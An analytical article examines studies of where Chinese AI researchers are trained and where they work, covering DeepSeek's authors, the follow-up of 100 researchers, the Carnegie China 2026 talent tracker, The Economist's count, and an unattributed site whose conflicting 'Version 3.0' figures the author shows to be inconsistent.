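Merging the profiles of researchers who share a name can add countries to a person's history but can't remove any, so it overstates a team's international experience. It also adds the namesake's papers and citations. An engineer who has never left China but shares a profile with a senior American cancer researcher appears to be a highly cited author with US experience. Some of the link between American ties and high citations may therefore be an artifact. The authors with US affiliations averaged 101 publications in 2025, which is a lot for a company that hires mainly recent graduates.

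Splitting has the opposite effect, since it can leave a researcher's American years in a profile that nobody checked. Affiliations also don't reliably show where someone earned a degree. Someone who took a master's in California without publishing would have no US address in OpenAlex, while someone who earned every degree in Beijing and visited Stanford for a summer might have one.

Gaps in the data add more uncertainty, since 85 of the 356 authors in the 2026 update had no known affiliation. If all 85 had spent their careers in China, the share who never left would rise from 54% to 65%, and if none had, it would fall to 41%. The higher end is more plausible. The ten authors whose profiles listed no institution in 2025 averaged fewer than five publications, which suggests they were junior local hires of the kind Liang prefers.

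Zegart and Johnston probably underestimated the share of DeepSeek's team without American experience and overestimated the advantage of those who had it.

Allen's essay comes closest to an independent check. Instead of using the database, Allen, who studies Chinese higher education, searched for online biographies of the 31 people who were core contributors to DeepSeek's papers or were listed as having left the company. He found the educational backgrounds of 22. Every core contributor to R1 whose background he could find had studied in China from college through graduate school, although one of the people he traced had been a visiting student at Stanford. Two people who had worked on another DeepSeek model had foreign doctorates, Zizheng Pan from Monash University in Australia and Xingchao Liu from the University of Texas at Austin.

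One person in 22 had an American degree, much lower than the 24% with an American affiliation in the Hoover study. The sample is small and leaves out nine people whose histories Allen couldn't find. But people with foreign degrees often maintain English-language profiles, so few of those nine are likely to have American PhDs.

Allen also looked at who had taught DeepSeek's researchers, which bears on whether returnees had passed on American training to students who never left. He expected the researchers to have studied under professors with Western degrees, but was mostly wrong. Of the 13 advisers he identified, eight had only Chinese degrees. Three had American doctorates, but two of those were teaching at American universities, so Baining Guo, a Cornell PhD at Microsoft and Tsinghua, was the only US-trained adviser working in China. However, only a few of the DeepSeek researchers had named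 their advisers, and Allen didn't trace the advisers' own teachers.

American influence also reached DeepSeek's staff through Microsoft. Guo had worked for the company's research arm, as had three other advisers on Allen's list, who were at Microsoft Research Asia. Xie had been an intern there. A researcher can learn a good deal at an American company's lab in Beijing without ever having a US address. Allen concluded that DeepSeek's young graduates "do not need the United States." His evidence supports this more clearly for American degrees than for American institutions in general.

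### The 100 researchers who were in America

Matt Sheehan still had the list of names from the tracker's first edition, and in December 2025 he and Zhuang used it to report where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 were working six years later. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. With a sample this small, the true share that had gone to China could be from about 5% to 18%, but that range rules out a mass departure.

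Sheehan and Zhuang had reason to expect more departures. Since 2018, Chinese researchers in America had faced visa delays, proposals to ban Chinese students, and espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. Travel had become difficult, and Chinese companies could offer more than before. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that America's success in keeping these researchers was "honestly quite surprising."

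Of the 87 who stayed, 41 were working for American companies, more than half of them for large ones such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors at US universities, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. American companies kept hiring people with similar backgrounds. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named came from China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star.

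The figure of 87 slightly overstates American retention because the list leaves out anyone who had returned to China before 2019. In the tracker's first edition, about 10% of Chinese-origin researchers with American graduate training had already returned. Combining the two figures suggests that nearly one in five of the original group was in China by 2025. The estimate is rough, since some of the 100 were still students in 2019.

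### Yang Zhilin and the value of a few returnees

The ten who went to China were unusually successful. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

The best known is Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI's founder. After graduating from Tsinghua in 2015, he went to Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. He returned to China in 2023. By the time Sheehan and Zhuang wrote about him, Moonshot had raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models were among the best that anyone could download and modify. Many American startups were building products on Kimi and other Chinese models.

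Yang is one person out of 100 in a count of returnees, but he matters far more than that in explaining how China came to have several leading AI labs. The same may be true of Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. The five professors may also have an outsized influence through their students.

Yang's career doesn't show that he needed Carnegie Mellon, though. He was already good enough to get in, and he might have founded a successful company after a doctorate at Tsinghua instead. Liang, with two degrees from Zhejiang, built a lab at least as prominent. Two founders are too few to show how much American training adds, but Liang's example makes it hard to argue that Chinese labs need an American-trained leader to succeed.

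### Why the two studies don't conflict

Zegart and Johnston report on their summary page that nearly 70% of DeepSeek's authors with US ties now work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 10% of the 100 researchers they studied now work there. The figures differ because the two pairs drew their researchers from different sources.

Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers are working in America, 100 of them go home, and DeepSeek hires five of those. A study that starts with the 1,000 will show that 90% stayed. A study that starts with DeepSeek's staff will show five people with American experience, all of whom returned. Both results are correct, but only the first can be used to calculate the share of researchers who returned. The second study leaves out the 900 who stayed because they had little chance of being an author of a DeepSeek paper.

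For people who worked for a Chinese company, 70% is surprisingly low. Some of the rest may have been interns who later went abroad, and others may be different people with the same names.

Zegart and Johnston nonetheless treated their result as evidence that America has trouble keeping the researchers it trains, which their data can't show. In the 2026 update they reported that the length of a person's stay in America didn't predict whether they returned, but only 13 people had stayed for five years or more, and everyone in the comparison was credited on a DeepSeek paper. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is much better suited to the question, and it shows that America kept most of the researchers it already had.

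Sheehan and Zhuang presented this as good news for the United States, but it also supports the independence claim. If only ten of the 100 had moved to China even by 2025, established researchers leaving America can't account for much of the growth in NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions between 2019 and 2022, and most of that growth must have come from people who trained in China, trained in other countries, or finished American degrees after 2019.

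The last group is the hardest to assess, because the 100 were all in America by 2019 and many had settled there before relations worsened. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30% of the AI researchers around him were going back. That is one person's impression, but *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also described a growing number of returns in June 2026. Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about people who never come. They suspected that a larger share of talented researchers were staying in China, which fits the rise in China's retention rate to nearly 70% by 2025. Neither a list of people in America nor a list of DeepSeek's authors can show how many of the researchers who stayed would once have gone to the United States for a PhD.

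## The 2026 edition, and an unattributed site using the tracker's name

MacroPolo closed in 2025 without counting another conference. In a farewell notice on archived pages such as the staff profile *Yuxi Yuan*, its team explained that the Paulson Institute would focus its research on supporting its own programs and that no new work would appear on the site. Damien Ma, MacroPolo's former managing director, went on to lead Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment. On September 23, 2026, he and Binyi Yang published a third edition of the tracker there, covering authors at NeurIPS 2025.

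The Carnegie Endowment reports that 57% of these authors had a first degree from China, up from 46% in 2022, while 13% had one from the United States. The share working in China rose from 27% to 41%, and the share working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%. China's retention rate rose from 57% to 69%. The United States (89%) and South Korea (77%) still had higher rates, while Europe's was 60%. Peking University replaced Google as the institution with the most top-tier researchers.

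The study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures closely match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. Of the about 10,300 people in the sample, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of roughly 2,160 people. The net figures therefore reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in 2025 alone, and they cover only the people in the sample.

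### Whether the new sample is fair

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors, or 40%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the data came from OpenReview, NeurIPS's submission platform, where researchers enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang processed the records using AI coding tools, with human checks, and covered people whose histories ran from first degree to current employer.

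MacroPolo's earlier samples were much smaller, but they were random. A sample of more than 10,000 people has a margin of error from chance alone of under one percentage point. Its size doesn't remove bias if some kinds of researcher are more likely than others to complete their profiles. If 44% of authors in China but only 37% of those in the United States had complete profiles, the two countries would have about the same number of authors, and China's lead would come entirely from the difference in completion rates.

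Such a gap is plausible because a doctoral student has a short history to enter and earned a first degree recently, while a senior professor may not bother to list a first degree. China's researchers are also younger. The Economist reports, using Digital Science figures, that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

The Economist had already published its own count of the same conference, in March 2026. It followed MacroPolo's method more closely, picking 600 papers at random and tracing the education of almost 4,000 authors using AI and manual searches.

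| NeurIPS 2025 authors | Carnegie edition | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the United States | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese retention rate | 69% | 68% |

The Economist's shares are lower for both countries, perhaps because it treated incomplete records differently, but both sources have about 1.2 authors working in China for each one in the United States. The workplace rows may not come from the sample of 4,000, because the country totals in The Economist's chart add up to about 5,760. That is close to the number of accepted papers, which suggests that The Economist counted one author per paper. Still, two different methods put China ahead and give nearly the same retention rate, so self-selection on OpenReview probably doesn't explain the main results.

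Some of the 2022 figures have also changed, which complicates comparisons with that year. MacroPolo put the Chinese-origin share at 47% in edition 2.0, and the Carnegie edition implies 46%, a difference that could be rounding. The American workplace share was 42% in edition 2.0, which MIT Technology Review described at the time as two-fifths, but is 46% in the Carnegie edition. China's workplace share went from 28% to 27%. Rounding can't account for either workplace change, since The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the new 2022 figures as 46.4% and 27.1%.

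Ma and Yang write that they used the same methodology as the earlier editions, which doesn't explain the revision. One possible cause, though only a guess, is a switch to counting people such as Microsoft's researchers in Beijing by their employer's headquarters, which would raise the American figure and lower the Chinese one. The revision changes the size of the fall in the American share, which is 12 points on the new figures and eight from the starting point MacroPolo published.

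### Where the growth happened

The retention rate and the Chinese-origin share both rose. In 2025, 57% of authors had a first degree from a Chinese university and 69% of those worked in China, so Chinese-origin researchers working in China made up 39% of all authors. Another 18% were Chinese-origin researchers working elsewhere. The table shows the same calculation for the three conferences, using the revised figures for 2022.

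| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese retention rate | 34% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in China, as a share of all authors | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| Chinese-origin authors elsewhere, as a share of all authors | 19% | 20% | 18% |

Nearly all the growth was in people working in China, which is why the retention rate doubled. The share working abroad barely changed, though their absolute number grew too. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors increased at the same rate, the number of Chinese-origin authors nearly quadrupled outside China and grew about sixteenfold inside it.

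The bottom row of the table can't support any finer conclusion. Rounding could move each result by up to about half a point in either direction, and sampling error is larger. With 675 people in the 2019 sample, the 19% has a margin of at least three points either way, so 19%, 20% and 18% could all reflect the same underlying share. The rise from 10% to 39% is far too large to come from either source of error. A steady share abroad also doesn't mean that the same people stayed there, since new students could have replaced people who went home.

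The calculation also shows how few foreigners work in Chinese AI. If 41% of authors worked in China and 39% were Chinese-origin researchers working there, only about 1–2% of authors had moved to China with a first degree from another country. The share of foreigners was much higher in the United States. Authors with American first degrees who worked there made up about 12% of all authors, so roughly two-thirds of authors working in the United States had a first degree from abroad.

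### Where they did their graduate study

The independence claim is about where China's researchers learned to do research. None of this evidence shows that directly, though The Economist's count comes closest. About three-fifths of the authors with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies in China. Among those who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 28% had returned, up from 12% in 2019.

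Of every 100 authors with Chinese first degrees, about 60 did their graduate study in China, so at most about 40 did it abroad. If 28% of those 40 came back, 11 are returnees. At a retention rate of 68%, 68 of the 100 work in China, so about 57 of the 68, or five in six, have no foreign graduate degree. The estimate is rough, because some people have graduate degrees from two countries and others have none, but it supports the independence claim. MacroPolo never published this figure. The share with American graduate degrees must be smaller than the remaining one in six, because that group includes people who studied in Britain, Singapore and other countries.

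The number of returnees has grown, but their share of the workforce has not. By a rough estimate, US-trained returnees made up six of every 34 Chinese-origin researchers in China in 2019, or 18%. In 2025, returnees from all countries made up about 16%.

Training in China looks less dominant in a separate dataset, Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*. It groups 10,969 "Chinese-affiliated" researchers by the year they finished, or will finish, a PhD. All have OpenReview profiles and published at NeurIPS or one of two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 1,480 people in the 2025 group, 596 (40%) have Chinese PhDs. Most of the others presumably trained abroad.

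The two results can both be true if they describe different groups. The Economist counted anyone who continued studying in China, including master's students, while the *Atlas* counts only doctorates. The *Atlas* also appears to include people who left China and never came back, and 21% of its researchers with Chinese PhDs now work outside China, so it is a poor guide to who works at Chinese labs. But it suggests that a large share of China's young research talent still goes abroad for a doctorate, even if Chinese labs can now fill most of their jobs without them.

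The *Atlas* also reports that people who return tend to do so seven to ten years later, so the current return rate for recent graduates may understate how many will eventually return. Its growth figures need more caution because the 2015 group, which has only 164 people, leaves out anyone who finished that year and stopped publishing before 2020. This makes the later groups look larger by comparison.

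MacroPolo included students in its 2019 sample and counted them at their universities. If the later conference counts did the same, some of the people who "stayed" in China, such as PhD students in Beijing, have not yet had to choose where to work.

### How the press read the results

The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) opened by saying that Silicon Valley's appeal to China's top AI researchers was "fading fast." Ma described both a push and a pull, with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI giving researchers a reason to stay in China. The Economist similarly cited Chinese recruitment plans with salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and Purdue University's decision to withdraw offers from more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese.

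"Fading fast" is an overstatement. According to the Carnegie edition, the share of researchers in the United States with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points after 2022. If that means a rise from edition 2.0's 38% to 42%, Chinese-origin researchers in the United States were about 14% of all authors in 2025. That is slightly below their share in 2022, but the conference was much larger. The Economist's count doesn't confirm the rise, however. In that count, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and the same share had an American one.

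Two weeks later, coverage of the same study carried nearly the opposite headline. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had moved the other way. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described that one researcher as having "made the reverse move from the United States to China."

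That wording is easy to misread. The ratio compares the number of people in the United States with Chinese first degrees to the number in China with American first degrees. It leaves out returnees such as Yang Zhilin, so it is good evidence only that China attracts few people who took their first degrees in America. It also depends on a small group, since about 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers in the American part of the sample would imply only about 50 people in China with American first degrees. If the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one, that group had only two or three people when the ratio was 46 to one, so the improvement for China may be due to chance.

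Chinese commentators were often more careful than the headlines. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* ("Where do the world's young people want to do research?", 2026) attributes China's lead mainly to training and keeping its own people. It calls the United States the largest magnet, notes that conference authors are only one kind of sample, and says that China has yet to prove it can attract top young researchers who aren't Chinese. It also reports a 21% fall in international applications for American PhDs starting in 2026–27. The fall came too late to affect the NeurIPS 2025 figures, but it may raise Chinese retention in a later edition even if Chinese training hasn't improved.

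ifeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) treats retention as the real reversal. Its headline also claims that the strongest papers all come from China, for which the main evidence is a single paper on image recognition, ResNet. Kaiming He and his co-authors wrote it in Beijing, at Microsoft's research lab. He studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and now teaches at MIT. His career shows how much China can produce without an American degree, but the lab belonged to an American company.

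The ifeng article summarizes a piece Ma wrote for the Washington Post. He argued that America's rapid progress depends heavily on Chinese talent, and urged Washington to revoke the order restricting Chinese graduate students.

### The other "Version 3.0"

Anyone searching for the tracker's latest edition may find very different numbers. In December 2025, a website with "archive" and "macropolo" joined in its address still displayed the notice that MacroPolo had stopped publishing. By mid-2026 it had a page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled "Version 3.0." According to the page, 38% of top researchers were educated in China, and of those, 72% work in the United States and only 11% remain in China, down from 16% in 2019.

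MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%. Both the Carnegie edition and The Economist found that China's retention rate was nearly 70% among NeurIPS 2025 authors, so for the site's 11% to be right, the rate would also have had to jump to that level within about a year.

The site's method is impossible as described. The site lists 9,087 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and claims that identifying all their authors yielded 4,622 people, or about one author for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than 25,000 authors. Elsewhere, the page describes the same 4,622 people as authors from NeurIPS 2024 only.

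Other pages on the site give different figures from the tracker page. The home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives the share trained in China as 47%, which matches MacroPolo's real result for 2022. *AI Talent* gives China's share as 29%, which matches the real result for 2019. The site's figure for the share of elite researchers employed by American institutions, 59%, is also the real 2019 figure. The site's 11% for Chinese-educated researchers who stay may also come from MacroPolo's 2019 results, where 11% was the share of all top-tier researchers employed by Chinese institutions.

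*America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, another page on the site, is dated June 9, 2020, and carries the names of three researchers, including Matt Sheehan. But it discusses data from NeurIPS 2024, held more than four years after that date, so someone has evidently put new text under the old names.

The site calls itself MacroPolo Archive and an independent research platform, but it doesn't name an owner, and there is no known evidence of who runs it. The web address may have changed owners after MacroPolo closed. Nothing on the site's tracker page connects its numbers to Ma, Yang or Carnegie China.

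The figures have spread anyway. The news site NewsBytes reported them as MacroPolo's. In the policy handout *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, Myers (2026) attributes the 72% to "one AI research tracker" and quotes the site's sentence about the 59% word for word. A Substack essay by ggtvstreams repeats the 38%, 72% and 11% and calls the result a brain drain. It also says that America's share of elite researchers fell from 20% to 12%. That matches The Economist's count, so the essay combines the site's 11% with a figure from a study that found 68% staying.

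A reader who trusted the site would reject the independence claim for a bad reason, believing that China can keep almost none of the researchers it educates. The two versions are easy to tell apart when their details are compared.

| | Carnegie edition | Unattributed site |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "AI Talent v3.0" | "Version 3.0" |
| Publisher | Carnegie China | "MacroPolo Archive," no named owner |
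| Conferences | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024 and ICLR 2025 |
| Researchers | 10,280 | 4,622 |
| First degree from China | 57% | 38% on the tracker page |
| Chinese-educated researchers working in China | 69% | 11% |

MacroPolo's last edition covered NeurIPS 2022. If a document credits MacroPolo with results from a later conference, those results probably came from the unattributed site or from Carnegie China.
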